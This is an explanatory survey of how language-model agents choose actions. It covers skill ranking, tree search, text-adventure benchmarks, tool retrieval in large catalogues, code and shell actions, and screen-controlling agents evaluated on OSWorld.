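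Ahn and colleagues tested SayCan on 101 instructions in a mock office kitchen, using PaLM-540B as the language model. SayCan chose a correct sequence of skills for 84% of the instructions, compared with 67% when it ignored the success estimates. The gap was widest on 11 instructions that depended on where the robot and objects already were, with 64% correct against 18%. The robot carried out 74% of all the instructions in the mock kitchen and 60% in a real one. The language model caused 65% of the errors, often by ending a task early, for example after the robot had brought only one of two objects.

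Multiplying the two numbers assumes that a failed skill makes no progress and does no harm. This is reasonable when a robot's hand closes on empty air, but not when it might knock over a glass. A better rule for such cases would subtract the expected harm from failure. SayCan also looks only one step ahead, and it scores all 551 descriptions at every step. The same approach could not score the 56 million possible `update_event` calls in the calendar example.

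### Propose, evaluate, select

In CALM, the language model proposes actions and a network trained on rewards evaluates them. In SayCan, the actions come from a fixed list, and the language model provides one of the two scores used to evaluate them. Sumers and colleagues include this sequence of proposing, evaluating and selecting actions in their general framework for agents. Proposals can also come from a search through a tool catalogue or from routines that the agent saved during earlier tasks.

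A tool-calling agent could sample several calls from its model and use a second model to choose one. Suppose each sampled call is right 30% of the time and the errors are independent. Five samples then contain at least one right call 83% of the time. If the evaluator picks a right call in 70% of those cases, the agent acts correctly 58% of the time. If the evaluator chooses at random, the agent is right 30% of the time, no better than with a single sample. The true gain is usually smaller than this because samples from one model tend to share mistakes. For example, if the user's request leaves out a date, all five calls may contain the same wrong guess.

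### Searching several steps ahead

An action can look good at first but fail to lead to the goal, so search methods follow several possible sequences before choosing one. *Playing With AI* (Gerrits, 2026), a study of chatbots that play *Zork I*, describes Tree of Thoughts as an extension of step-by-step reasoning that explores several paths. The model writes a few possible next steps and rates each one. A program keeps the best, asks the model to extend them, and can return to an earlier branch when a path fails.

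Searching over partial solutions requires extra model queries. Suppose the program asks for three continuations of each partial solution, rates each one in a separate query, and keeps the best two. The first level takes one query to propose and three to rate. Each later level takes two to propose and six to rate. A four-level search therefore needs 28 queries, compared with four for a model that writes one step at a time. Apart from the queries used, abandoning a branch has no consequences, because the branch exists only as text.

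Tree search has to try actions in the environment. Jericho's save and load functions make this possible in text games, since a program can try a command, look at the result and restore the earlier state. *TextQuests* (Phan, Mazeika and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of 25 adventure games from the 1980s, found that even language-model agents playing without search did notably better when they could return to any earlier step.

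A web agent usually cannot save a website's state and return to it later. To try another branch, it may have to reopen the first page and repeat the actions that led to the fork. With three candidates at each of three steps, there are 27 possible sequences, which share 39 distinct moves. An agent that can restore saved states makes each of these moves once, while an agent that repeats every sequence from the start makes 81 moves. An agent without search makes only three. At five seconds a move, repeating every sequence takes nearly seven minutes, compared with 15 seconds without search, not counting the queries that evaluate the pages. Search programs reduce the number of moves by exploring only the branches that look promising, but this depends on the evaluator being right early on.

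Repeating actions also fails if the site has changed, for instance because someone else has bought the last ticket. And many actions can't be undone. An agent can't recall an email or take back a payment by returning to the previous page. Even moving the budget meeting back to its original time may not undo the first move, because Priya may already have received a notice and rearranged her day. A cautious agent can still search over actions that only read data, such as calls to `search_calendar`, and wait to make the call that changes something until it has compared the options.

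### Simulating outcomes instead

When an agent cannot safely try an action, it can use a world model to predict what would happen next. The agent can then search through simulated outcomes and carry out only the action it chooses. *PriorZero* (2026) combines a world model with a language model's preferences over actions. It alternates between training the two, using the world model's value estimates to improve the language model. On four Jericho games, the language model also played better on its own as training went on.

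*PriorZero* trained separately on each game and used action spaces of 12 to 55 commands, so it addresses ranking a short list more than finding sensible commands among millions. An agent for office software would also need a world model that works for tools not seen in training.

Prediction errors build up over a sequence. If each simulated step is right 95% of the time, every step is right in about 77% of five-step simulations and about 60% of ten-step ones. Some facts are also impossible to predict. If nothing in the calendar assistant's context shows whether Friday at 14:00 is free, the assistant has to run the search to find out.

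### How current models play without these aids

Current models write acceptable commands directly, without a separate list of candidates or a ranking network. In *TextQuests*, at each of up to 500 steps, the agent reads the full game history, reasons briefly and gives one command. Phan and colleagues measured progress by the share of essential puzzles and milestones the agent completed. They ran each model with and without the official hint booklets, which give graded and often cryptic clues.

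| Model | Progress without hints (%) | Progress with hints (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 37.8 | 70.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 33.9 | 68.0 |
| Grok 4 | 31.2 | 61.4 |
| o3 | 30.9 | 60.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 23.2 | 60.6 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 15.2 | 23.8 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 12.0 | 18.1 |

The hints nearly doubled GPT-5's progress, and most of the other leading models improved by at least as large a factor. Because the hints mainly help with puzzles rather than the wording of commands, this suggests that the stronger models could already write most of the commands they needed but did not know which ones would solve the puzzles. These models also lost track of long histories. In *Wishbringer*, most models climbed a cliff and then failed to get down, although they only had to reverse the directions recorded in their context.

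These percentages are not comparable with CALM's because the games and the measure differ. *Zork I* allows a closer comparison, since several studies report the game's score out of 350. CALM scored 30 and the agent from Ryu and colleagues scored 46, both after long training on the game. In February 2026, Gerrits found that Claude Opus 4.5 scored about 75 without such training. Neither a detailed manual nor extended thinking helped the models.

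Gerrits describes failures that knowledge of language alone does not prevent. ChatGPT 5.2 returned several times to a mailbox it had already emptied. In a maze, Claude dropped its lantern to mark the path and later entered a dark area without a light. A filter like CALM could let through the commands to open the mailbox and drop the lantern, since both are grammatical and a person might type them. An agent needs the game's history to know that opening the mailbox again is pointless, and leaving the lantern behind becomes a problem many moves later.

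Ordinary knowledge seems to help most in games that resemble ordinary life. In Entropic Thoughts' *Evaluating LLMs Playing Text Adventures*, Grok 4 earned 86% of the chosen achievements in *9:05*, which opens with a ringing phone and a late start for work, but only 15% in *Lockout*. Some successes may also come from memory. In IBM's *Classic text games are the new frontier for AI benchmarking*, the computer scientist Mark Riedl warns that larger models are more likely to have memorised the games. New games are therefore a useful check. In *My Text-Based Adventure Benchmark Cracked by Claude Opus 5*, the blogger derekjames reports that Claude Opus 5, a 2026 model, solved a ten-room adventure derekjames had written from scratch, which included three hidden keys and a rotating room.

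Experience with a particular game can supply some of the missing values. In *Balances*, CALM and the agents it was compared with never averaged more than 10 of 51 points. *Meta-TTL* (2026) gave a language-model agent six attempts of 50 steps each and revised a list of recommended commands between attempts. Each revision kept the commands that had earned points and added an untested idea. After the first attempt, the idea was to cast a wing-growing spell on a nearby horse and then ride it. The horse carried the player across a chasm, which earned five more points. The score rose from 10 to 25 over the six attempts.

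Other agents do not improve with practice. Epoch AI, a research group, had Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 play the card game *Earthborne Rangers* up to 30 times each. The models had the rulebook, a database of cards and instructions encouraging them to take notes. Their scores did not rise with repeated play and stayed far below an expert player's 20 out of 21.

In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra won *NetHack*, a long dungeon game in which death is permanent. *An LLM Beat NetHack* (Kenny, 2026) reports that it won on its third attempt, after 37,140 game turns. The agent had access to the game's source code, kept notes in files and wrote its own harness, including helper programs for the tedious parts. Kenny had assumed for months that a person would have to design the harness.

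## Finding the right tool among thousands

A language model can call only the tools whose definitions are in its context. In the calendar example, the harness listed both tools at the start. An agent that works across many services may have thousands of tools, and a list that long takes a lot of compute to process and makes the right tool harder to pick out. Many large systems therefore search the catalogue and show the model only a few tools at a time.

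### What a long list costs

Anthropic gives the example of an assistant with five MCP servers, for GitHub, Slack, Sentry, Grafana and Splunk. Their 58 tool definitions take up about 55,000 tokens before the user types anything. The average is around 950 tokens per tool, and Slack's definitions average twice that.

*Scalable LLM Agent Tool Access in the Cloud* (Li, Song et al., 2026) describes a gateway that Alibaba Cloud runs between agents and its services. Definitions of 125 of the company's tools fill Claude Opus 4.5's 200,000-token context window, and 774 fill Gemini 3 Flash's million-token window. A single security service has more than 900 tools. Long lists also slow models down. With 120 tools, Qwen3-Max took over 100 seconds to choose one and write its arguments.

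Accuracy also falls as the list of tools grows. On ToolBench, a public collection of tools and requests, Li and colleagues found that a Qwen model chose the right tool for 92.4% of requests from a list of 15 tools, but for only 78.2% from a list of 640. In another of their tests, the share of requests on which the model called no tool rose from 8% to 19% as the list grew. According to Anthropic's documentation page *Tool search tool*, Claude's choices get significantly worse beyond 30 to 50 tools.

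### How tool retrieval works

Tool retrieval works like a search engine for tools. Software indexes the tools' names and descriptions in advance. For each request, it scores the tools against the request and returns the $k$ highest-scoring tools, where $k$ is often between 5 and 20. The harness puts their definitions in the context, and the model chooses among them and writes the call as usual.

Two common ways to score a tool's relevance to a request are BM25 and embedding search. BM25, a standard search formula, counts the words that the request and the tool's description share and gives rare words more weight. Embedding search uses a neural network to turn each text into a vector, so that texts with similar meanings have vectors pointing in similar directions. If a user asks to "push back my call with Priya", BM25 may find no word in common with the description of `update_event`, while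 embedding search can still match the two. BM25 is better at matching exact product names and identifiers, which embeddings tend not to distinguish clearly.

The Alibaba gateway runs both searches and merges the two rankings. If $r_1(t)$ and $r_2(t)$ are a tool's positions in the two lists, its combined score is

$$\text{score}(t) = \frac{1}{c + r_1(t)} + \frac{1}{c + r_2(t)}$$

where $c$ is a constant that softens the advantage of first place. With $c = 60$, a common choice, a tool that comes second in both lists scores 0.032, and a tool that comes first in one and fiftieth in the other scores 0.025.

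With 3,616 cloud tools, this method put the right tool among the top 15 for 98.2% of requests, compared with 83.1% for embeddings alone and 67.7% for BM25 alone. The model then chose the right tool for 81.6% of requests, so it chose wrongly about one time in six when the right tool was on the list. Showing 15 tools instead of a fixed list of 372 cut the average time to choose from 56 seconds to 6, and the tokens used from about 506,000 to 21,000. Alibaba Cloud made these measurements of its own product.

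### Why ordinary search does poorly on tools

ToolLLM, a 2023 research project, brought the problem to a large scale. Its ToolBench collection has 16,464 API endpoints, or operations that programs can call over the internet (Hong, Dong and colleagues, *Tools Are Not Islands*, 2026). The ToolLLM team trained a retriever on this collection that finds ToolBench's own tools almost perfectly. But Li and colleagues found that it put the right tool in the top 15 only 78.6% of the time on the 3,616 Alibaba tools. It had apparently learned how ToolBench describes tools more than how to match tools to requests in general.

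ToolRet, a 2025 benchmark, combines 35 datasets into 7,961 requests and about 44,000 tools. Search models that do well on ordinary documents do poorly on it. *Tool Recommendation for Multi-Step Agents* (Partee, Stevens and colleagues, 2026) quotes some of its original results. BM25 put every tool a request needed in the top ten 22% of the time, and a neural system with ten billion parameters did so 34%.

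*Multi-Field Tool Retrieval* (Tang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives several reasons why the right tool is hard to find. Documentation is often incomplete, and some of it lists parameter names without explaining them. Users also describe goals, while documentation describes operations. *Beyond Single-Shot* (Fang and Glass, 2026) gives the example of a user who wants a recording to be "high quality". The right tool is `scipy.signal.lfilter`, but its description is about filtering data along one dimension.

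A tool's description can also match the request even though the tool is unusable because the user has not supplied the inputs it requires. Tang and colleagues therefore rewrite each tool's documentation into four fields (purpose, parameters, response and examples), match each field to the request separately, and lower the score of tools whose parameters match nothing in it. This could wrongly lower the score of `update_event`, which requires an identifier that the user does not know and the agent must get from another tool.

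### Requests that need several tools

To move a meeting, the assistant needs `search_calendar` as well as `update_event`, even though the user never mentions a search. If a retriever finds each required tool with probability 0.9, independently of the others, it finds all the tools for a four-tool task only 66% of the time ($0.9^4$).

Zhang (2026) measured this effect on ToolRet in *Completeness and Cost of Retrieval Structures for Multi-Tool Requests in LLM Agents*. The table shows one embedding model's results when it returned ten tools. The last column shows the average share found, raised to the power of the number of tools.

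| Tools required | Average share found (%) | All found (%) | All found if chances were equal and independent (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 67 | 67 | 67 |
| 2 | 61 | 43 | 37 |
| 3 | 47 | 17 | 10 |
| 4 or more | 46 | 13 | 4 or less |

Complete sets are somewhat more common than they would be if each tool were retrieved independently, probably because some requests are easy to match with every tool they require. They are still rare for requests that need three or more tools.

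An agent usually fails a task if even one tool it needs is missing. Zhang had an agent attempt 60 tasks in AppWorld, a simulation of everyday apps, with 16 tools that a retriever had chosen for each task. The agent succeeded on all 21 tasks for which the retriever had chosen every required tool, and on 2 of the other 39. When Zhang gave it exactly the required tools, it completed 26 of those 39, so the difficulty of the tasks explains only part of the gap.

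### Four methods from 2026

HYSET, the method of Hong and colleagues, scores whole sets of tools. In their example, a traveller asks for flights, a hotel, the weather and a currency conversion. Much of the request is about flights, so a retriever that scores tools one at a time returns three flight tools and a hotel tool, and misses the other two. HYSET gives a request $x$ and a set $E$ of $m$ tools the score

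$$F(x, E) = \sum_{a < b} z_a^\top M_m z_b + F_{\text{align}}(x, E)$$

$z_a$ is a learned vector for tool $a$, and the sum covers every pair of tools in the set. The matrix $M_m$ is used to score how well the two tools in each pair go together, based on their vectors. $F_{\text{align}}$ measures how well the set fits the request.

HYSET's matrix depends on the size of the tool set because tools combine differently in larger tasks. In ToolBench, weather and currency tools appear together in 0.4% of two-tool sets but in 23% of four-tool sets. Scoring every possible set would take too long, so HYSET first picks 20 promising tools and scores all 21,699 sets of up to five of them.

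HYSET's top five results contained every required tool for about 78% of ToolBench requests, compared with 70% for the best earlier method. Zhang trained a simplified version on 90 AppWorld requests, and it never found a complete set of tools. That version lacked a reward for successful execution, but Hong and colleagues found that removing this reward lowered performance by less than one percentage point. The small amount of training data is a likelier cause of the failure, since Hong's team trained on about 200,000 requests.

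TOOLQP, by Fang and Glass, uses a small model (1.7 billion parameters) to split a request into sub-tasks and write a search for each one, reading the results before writing the next. For "modify password", a single search finds `ModifyPassword` but misses `GetUserToken`, which supplies a required token. TOOLQP finds both. On the parts of ToolRet that differed from its training data, it raised the share of requests for which the top ten results included every needed tool from 27.0% to 35.8%. It also raised an agent's success rate from 52% to 60% on one set of ToolBench tasks and from 40% to 48% on another.

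TRACER uses the calls that the agent has already made. Kher, DK and colleagues (2026), in *TRACER*, store successful past sequences of calls in a tree. At each step, TRACER finds the branch that matches the current sequence and considers the tools that came next in the past. Apart from a scaling factor that does not change the ranking, each one scores

$$s(t) = w\,P(t) + (1 - w)\,L(t)$$

where $P(t)$ is the logarithm of how often tool $t$ came next, and $L(t)$ is higher when the current conversation resembles the earlier ones in which it did. A small model sets the weight $w$ at each step. After two calendar searches, for instance, most past sequences might continue with `update_event`.

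In a simulated retail and telecoms business with 128 tools, GPT-5.4 chose the right next tool 57.2% of the time when given the full list and 61.9% of the time when given only TRACER's top five, which used 80% fewer input tokens. Each step in that test started from a correct history. When the agent had to build on its own earlier calls, both methods succeeded about 58% of the time, though TRACER still used 61% fewer tokens per step. TRACER depends on records of similar work and relies on tool descriptions when a sequence is new.

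BRIA tries several candidates before the agent commits to one. In *Explore Separately, Adopt Selectively* (Mazhar, Maekawa and Bhutani, 2026), an agent had to find out which video game a customer had bought on a certain date, without knowing which of two databases held the record. An agent that tried one source at a time stopped at the first plausible record, which did not name the game. BRIA explores each database in a separate branch with its own context. The main agent then compares the results and keeps only the useful ones, so failed attempts do not fill its context.

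On MCP-Atlas, a benchmark of tasks that use real MCP servers, BRIA raised Gemini 3.8 Flash's score from 75.4 to 89.8, the largest gain among three models. GPT-6 Luna gained about two points. The test used only tools that read data, so the agent could abandon a branch without undoing anything.

These results come from different benchmarks, so they do not show which method is best. Zhang compared several related designs under the same conditions on AppWorld and MCP-Bench, another set of tasks with real servers. The table shows how often all the required tools were among the first 16.

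| Method | AppWorld (%) | MCP-Bench (%) | Typical model queries per request | Needed in advance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 0.0 | 12.6 | 0 | Nothing |
| Embedding search (e5-base) | 6.4 | 33.0 | 0 | Nothing |
| Splitting the request, then embedding search | 3.5 | 35.9 | 1 | Nothing |
| Graph of which tools feed which (Graph-of-Skills) | 9.6 | 24.3 | 0 | A graph of the tools |
| A model browsing app by app (AnyTool) | 30.1 | 39.8 | 31–38 | Tools grouped by app |
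| A retriever trained on sets of tools (COLT) | 32.8 | 58.3 | 0 | 75–90 labelled requests |

Of the two best methods, COLT requires example requests for the same tools, and AnyTool takes about five minutes per request. More than half of the tools that COLT missed on AppWorld were in positions 17 to 50 of its ranking, so a longer list would recover many of them. AnyTool usually found the tool that the request named but not the tools that supply that tool's inputs.

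### Search as a tool

A model can also run the search itself by calling a search tool. In Anthropic's version, the developer sends every tool definition to the company's servers but marks most of them as deferred, which keeps them out of the model's context. The model starts with the search tool and perhaps three to five tools it uses often. To find another tool, it writes a query in plain words or as a text pattern. The server finds three to five matching tools and adds their full definitions at that point in the conversation. The start of the input stays the same, so caching still works.

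In Anthropic's example with more than 50 tools, the search tool cut the initial context from about 77,000 tokens to 8,700. The pattern search depends heavily on wording, so a search for "reschedule" would miss `update_event` if no part of its definition contained that word. According to the documentation, developers also cannot combine the search tool with sample calls, which are Anthropic's remedy for ambiguous arguments.

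In November 2025, Anthropic reported that the search tool raised Claude Opus 4's accuracy on tasks with large tool libraries from 49% to 74%, and Opus 4.5's from 79.5% to 88.1%. Anthropic sells the feature, ran the tests internally and did not describe the tasks. Opus 4.5 had less to gain because it was already much more accurate with the full list of tools, but search removed a similar share of errors for both models, 49% for Opus 4 and 42% for Opus 4.5.

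Partee and colleagues found no such gain in accuracy when they tested a search tool from their own company, Arcade.dev, with newer models in 2026. Agents did office tasks in services such as Gmail, Slack and Salesforce, either with a list of 100 tools or by searching the same 100. OpenAI's Codex completed 276 of 327 sessions with search and 273 with the list. Anthropic's Claude Code completed 74 of 81 with search and 76 with the list. Search lowered the total bill by about 14%, although the saving with Codex alone was small enough to be due to chance.

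Ranking errors were rare in that test. The first search returned every required tool in 304 of the 327 Codex sessions. Of the 24 missing tools, only one was missed because of a ranking error, and most of the others because the agent had not asked for them.

Searching also demands more of the model than reading a list. Zhang cites results from GatewayBench, a comparison of MCP gateways. Replacing GPT-5.4 with the older GPT-5.1 lowered task success by 38 points on gateways where the agent had to discover tools in stages, and by 12 points on gateways that listed every tool.

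### Long tasks in a large catalogue

*PlanBench-XL* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models on 327 tasks in a simulated retail business with 1,665 tools. The shortest solutions take five to nine different tool calls, and most of the intermediate steps are not in the request. The agent starts with no tools. It can search for tools that use information it already has, tools that produce information it wants, or both.

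| Model | Tasks solved (%) | Turns per task | Searches per tool call | Invalid calls (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 77.1 | 20 | 1.6 | 0.7 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 63.1 | 31 | 2.8 | 8.3 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 52.2 | 58 | 10.4 | 2.9 |
| GPT-5.4 | 51.9 | 23 | 2.7 | 6.3 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 19.0 | 19 | 2.2 | 21.5 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 3.1 | 11 | 2.0 | 51.7 |
| Qwen3-32B | 2.8 | 12 | 1.6 | 10.1 |
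| Qwen3-14B | 0.9 | 36 | 0.1 | 3.9 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.0 | 26 | 0.2 | 6.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.0 | 22 | 1.5 | 18.0 |

Gemini 3.5 Flash searched ten times for every tool call but solved far fewer tasks than Gemini 3.1 Pro, so searching more often did not guarantee success. The better models more often worked backwards, searching for tools that would produce the information they needed, while weak models mostly looked for tools they could run straight away.

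Agents often failed because they chose badly among tools they had already found. Liu and colleagues looked at the calls that made no progress in failed attempts by four of the models. For 78% of these calls, the agent had already retrieved a tool that would have helped. The agents tended to pick tools from their latest searches, but the useful one was often further back in the context.

Finding the tools also remains a serious problem. Mazhar and colleagues ran newer models on 75 of these tasks, with a stricter rule that also required the agent to call every tool in a reference solution. When given only the necessary tools, Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM-5.3 Flash solved every task and GPT-6 Luna solved 76%. When the models had to use BRIA to find the tools among 1,897, Gemini 3.8 Flash solved 37%, GLM-5.3 Flash 39% and GPT-6 Luna 23%. An agent may have one helpful tool available and still lack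 others it needs to finish the task.

Liu and colleagues also replaced some of the useful tools with broken or misleading ones, always leaving at least one way to solve the task. When only the longest route remained, GPT-5.4's success rate fell from 52% to 11%. Tools that silently returned wrong values did more harm than those that returned an error message, because the agents often passed the wrong values on to later calls.

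### When to list every tool

A full list is usually better for a small set of tools. Anthropic sees less benefit from search when there are fewer than ten tools, when their definitions are short, or when the agent uses every tool in every session. Partee and colleagues estimate that a list is cheaper below about 25 to 28 tools. In their tests of short lookups with 8 to 37 tools, search increased the input by a median of 22%, because each search adds a turn. Agents that searched three times in one task used about a third more input than they did with a full list of 100 tools.

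A model can also choose better from the full list of tools than from a poor retriever's selection. In one of the tests by Kher and colleagues, a Grok 4 model chose the right next tool 62% of the time from the full list, but only 36% from the ten tools whose descriptions best matched the conversation. Matching by description works better when a request names the operation the user wants, but in the middle of a task, the next step is often a lookup that nobody has mentioned.

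For catalogues of a few hundred tools, the choice between listing every tool and retrieving a subset depends on how much a missing tool matters. The 456 tools in Zhang's AppWorld test take up about 65,000 tokens, which fits in the context window of most current models. Listing them all would ensure that no required tool was missing, whereas the best retriever found the complete set for only a third of the requests. However, Zhang did not test an agent with the full list, and the model might choose less accurately from 456 tools than from 16.

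## Code, the command line and the screen as action spaces

Instead of a long list of tools, a developer can give an agent a few general actions that combine without limit, such as running Python code, typing commands into a shell (a text interface for controlling a computer), or using the mouse and keyboard. One such action can replace hundreds of narrow tools, but its argument can be almost anything, so the harness is much less able to predict what an action will do before running it.

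### Code as an action

In the calendar example, the model wrote one call, read the result and then wrote the next. When code is the action, the model writes a short program that calls the tools as functions. The program can store one tool's result and pass it to another, repeat a step for every item in a list, or choose between steps with an if-statement. The harness runs the program and returns whatever it prints.

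Wang, Chen and colleagues named this approach CodeAct and compared it with tool calls written as JSON or in a fixed text format (*Executable Code Actions Elicit Better LLM Agents*, 2024). They tested 17 models on 82 tasks in areas such as finance and travel planning. Most tasks needed several calls to several tools, and the models had up to ten turns per task and no worked examples. GPT-4 Turbo solved 61 tasks with code, 44 with text and 43 with JSON, and it needed about two fewer turns per task with code. Code was the best or joint best format for 12 of the 17 models.

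Code's advantage seems to come from combining calls. On a separate test in which each task needed only one call, GPT-4 Turbo did better with JSON (82.7%) than with code (76.7%). Weaker models gained little from code on the harder tasks, and no open model solved more than 16% of them in any format. All 17 models date from 2023 or earlier, so the size of the gap is weak evidence about current ones.

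### A travel-budget check in one script

In November 2025, Anthropic added a similar feature, programmatic tool calling, to its developer platform. In Anthropic's example, a manager asks which members of a team overspent their travel budget in the third quarter. The model has three tools, which return the team's members, one person's expenses, and the budget for a job level. The team has 20 people and over 2,000 expense lines. With ordinary calls, every line enters the context and the model must add up the amounts itself. Requesting all 20 expense lists in one output would reduce the number of queries, but every line would still enter the context.

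With the new feature, the model writes a script. A simplified version looks like this:

```python
over = []
for person in get_team_members("engineering"):
    items = get_expenses(person["id"], "Q3")
    spent = sum(item["amount"] for item in items)
    limit = get_budget_by_level(person["level"])["travel_limit"]
    if spent > limit:
        over.append((person["name"], spent, limit))
print(over)
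```

The script runs on Anthropic's servers. When it reaches `get_expenses`, it pauses, and the developer's software receives a request with the tool's name and arguments, as it would for an ordinary call. The result goes back to the script instead of to the model. At the end, the model reads only what the script prints, about one kilobyte of text listing the two or three people over budget and their amounts. Anthropic gives the size of the raw data as 50 kilobytes or more in one place and 200 kilobytes in another.

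The measured savings are smaller than in this example. On complex research tasks, average token use fell 37%, from 43,588 to 27,297. The savings are probably smaller for research because the model has to read much of what it finds. Accuracy rose from 25.6% to 28.5% on an internal test of finding information and from 46.5% to 51.2% on another benchmark. Anthropic ran these tests itself and did not give the number of tasks, so the accuracy gains could partly be chance. The comparison by Wang and colleagues independently supports the general idea, though it did not test this product.

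A script can also hide mistakes, because the model writes it before seeing any data. If the model guesses the wrong name for a field, the script crashes and the error message helps the model fix it, but a wrong assumption about the data may cause no error. Anthropic's script, for example, adds up every expense line without checking that it is for travel. If the expense system also returned a laptop purchase, the script could report the employee as over the travel budget. The model would see only the inflated total, though it might notice the laptop if it read the individual lines.

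Anthropic advises developers to describe exactly what each tool returns, and to use ordinary tool calls when the model should reason about intermediate results. Its guide *Manage tool context* suggests scripts mainly for repetitive chains of small calls.

### The command line

An agent can also combine shell commands. For example, `grep -rl "budget" . | wc -l` counts the files in a folder that mention "budget" by passing search results to a program that counts lines. A shell gives an agent access to every program installed on the computer, and models' training text contains many shell commands.

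*SWE-agent* (Yang, Jimenez and colleagues, 2024) tested whether the shell's design suits a language model. The agents worked on SWE-bench, a benchmark that requires fixing a reported problem in a real Python project so that the project's tests pass. A plain shell has no simple command for changing a few lines in the middle of a file, and it does not warn the agent when an edit breaks the code.

The researchers kept the ordinary shell commands and added a small set designed for a model. One opens a file and shows 100 numbered lines at a time. Another replaces a range of lines and immediately shows the result, but discards the edit if a syntax checker finds a serious error. The search commands return up to 50 matches. If there are more, the agent gets a message to narrow the query instead. The harness also shortens all but the latest five observations to one line each.

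The table shows GPT-4 Turbo's results on 300 SWE-bench tasks with the full design, with one part changed at a time, and with a plain shell.

| Interface | Tasks solved (%) |
|---|---|
| Full SWE-agent | 18.0 |
| No syntax check on edits | 15.0 |
| No edit command | 10.3 |
| No search commands | 15.7 |
| Search results shown one at a time | 12.0 |
| File viewer shows 30 lines | 14.3 |
| File viewer shows the whole file | 12.7 |
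| All earlier observations kept in full | 15.0 |
| No worked example in the prompt | 16.3 |
| Plain shell, with a worked example | 11.0 |
| Plain shell, without a worked example | 7.3 |

Yang and colleagues report that SWE-agent scored 10.7 percentage points higher than the plain shell, but only SWE-agent had a worked example in that comparison. The gain was 7 points when both had one and 9 when neither did, which is still large for a change that didn't alter the model. The smaller differences in the table are less certain, since three points is only nine tasks.

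Showing search results one at a time, as code editors do for people, was worse than having no search commands. The agent tended to step through every match, which used up its budget or its context. The syntax check helped because failed edits often led to more failed edits. When the agent began an edit, it eventually succeeded 90.5% of the time, but only 57.2% once an attempt had failed.

It is less clear how much a special interface helps current models. R&D World (2026) lists Claude Fable 5 at 95.0% on SWE-bench Verified, a checked selection of tasks from the same benchmark, but that score reflects both the model and its harness. In Bolin's example, OpenAI's Codex reads files with the ordinary `cat` command, so a strong agent can evidently work without a special file viewer. Digital Applied (2026), a marketing firm's site, reports that the same model's scores differed by up to 5.2 points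 across three harnesses. That would be a small effect compared with the improvement in models since 2024. But harnesses differ in more than their commands, so measuring the effect of the special commands requires testing one current model with and without them.

*From Human Interfaces to Agent Interfaces* (2026) treats designs like SWE-agent's as a temporary fix for software built for people, and argues that developers should build software for agents to call directly. Until they do, agents will be able to use much existing software only through a screen.

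### From a screenshot to a click

The harness of a screen-controlling agent sends the model a screenshot, and the model writes an action such as `click(300, 540)`. Software then clicks at the point 300 pixels from the left edge and 540 from the top, and the harness returns a new screenshot. A screen of 1920 by 1080 pixels has about two million points to click. A drag has a start point and an end point, so there are about four trillion possible drags. Many of these actions are equivalent, because clicking any pixel of a button does the same thing.

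"Grounding" means finding the right point on the screen from a description. Developers train models to do this with screenshots, each paired with a request and the correct location. *NorthCUA Technical Report* (2026), which describes a family of open models for controlling computers, gives the example of locating a drawing program's zoom tool. The request may describe what a control does instead of how it looks, so the model also has to know what the icons mean.

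A harness can label the elements on the screen so that the model doesn't have to estimate coordinates. Many programs provide an accessibility tree, a structured list of their buttons, menus and text fields that screen readers for blind people also use. The harness can give the model this list as text. It can also draw a numbered box around each element, a method called Set-of-Mark. The model then writes a number, and the harness converts it to coordinates. Labelling doesn't work well for a spreadsheet with hundreds of cells or for a point inside a photograph, and some programs provide no usable tree.

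Small errors in the coordinates can change what an action does. Suppose the calendar assistant moves the budget meeting by dragging it to 14:00 on Friday, in a week view where an hour is 48 pixels tall and events snap to the nearest quarter-hour. A quarter-hour is 12 pixels, so an error of more than six pixels changes the time. If the agent drops the event seven pixels too high, which is less than 1% of the screen's height, the meeting starts at 13:45 and overlaps with the one that ends at 14:00. The calendar shows no error message, so the agent notices the mistake only if it reads the next screenshot carefully.

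Taking a new screenshot after every action is slow, so NorthCUA's harness lets the model write several actions in one output and runs them in order. This works for filling in a form whose layout stays the same. But if the first click opens an unexpected window, the remaining clicks may land on the wrong thing, because the model chose them from the old screenshot.

### OSWorld

*OSWorld* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) is the best-known test of this kind of agent. It has 369 tasks in real applications, including a web browser, an email program and a spreadsheet, and 101 of the tasks involve more than one application. Each task runs in a virtual machine, a simulated computer that the harness can reset. Some tasks start with work already under way, such as an open document.

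The benchmark scores the result, regardless of how the agent reached it. It uses 134 checking functions that inspect, for instance, a saved spreadsheet or the browser's stored cookies. Thirty of the tasks are impossible, often because they ask for a feature that does not exist, and the agent passes these by declaring failure.

Computer science students who had not used the software before completed 72.4% of the tasks, with a median time of just under two minutes. The table shows the percentage completed by some 2024 models, by type of input.

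| Model | Accessibility tree | Screenshot | Both | Numbered boxes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 12.2 | – | – | – |
| GPT-4V | – | 5.3 | 12.2 | 11.8 |
| GPT-4o | 11.4 | 5.0 | 11.2 | 4.6 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 4.8 | 5.4 | 5.1 | 7.8 |
| Claude 3 Opus | – | 2.4 | 4.4 | 6.7 |

No model scored above 5.8% from screenshots alone, while an agent that declared every task impossible would have scored 8.1%. The accessibility tree more than doubled the scores of GPT-4V and GPT-4o, which suggests that they often failed because they could not locate things on the screen. Numbered boxes helped some models but not GPT-4o.

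The research group behind the benchmark, XLANG Lab, later fixed more than 300 problems in it and renamed it OSWorld-Verified. Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026), a copy of the official results from August, and The Decoder's *Google bakes computer control directly into Gemini 3.5 Flash* give these recent scores:

| Agent | Score (%) |
|---|---|
| Students, on the original version | 72.4 |
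| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 78.4 |
| GPT-5.5 | 78.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 83.4 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 86.0 |
| Intelligence-Indeed Agent | 90.2 |

Claude Fable 5 got its score without an accessibility tree or code, so the best models can now locate most controls from the screenshot alone. They have clearly passed the students' score, but the students were new to the software and worked on the tasks before they were repaired. People who used these programs every day would probably do better. Fable 5 could also take up to 100 steps per task, while the models of 2024 were limited to 15.

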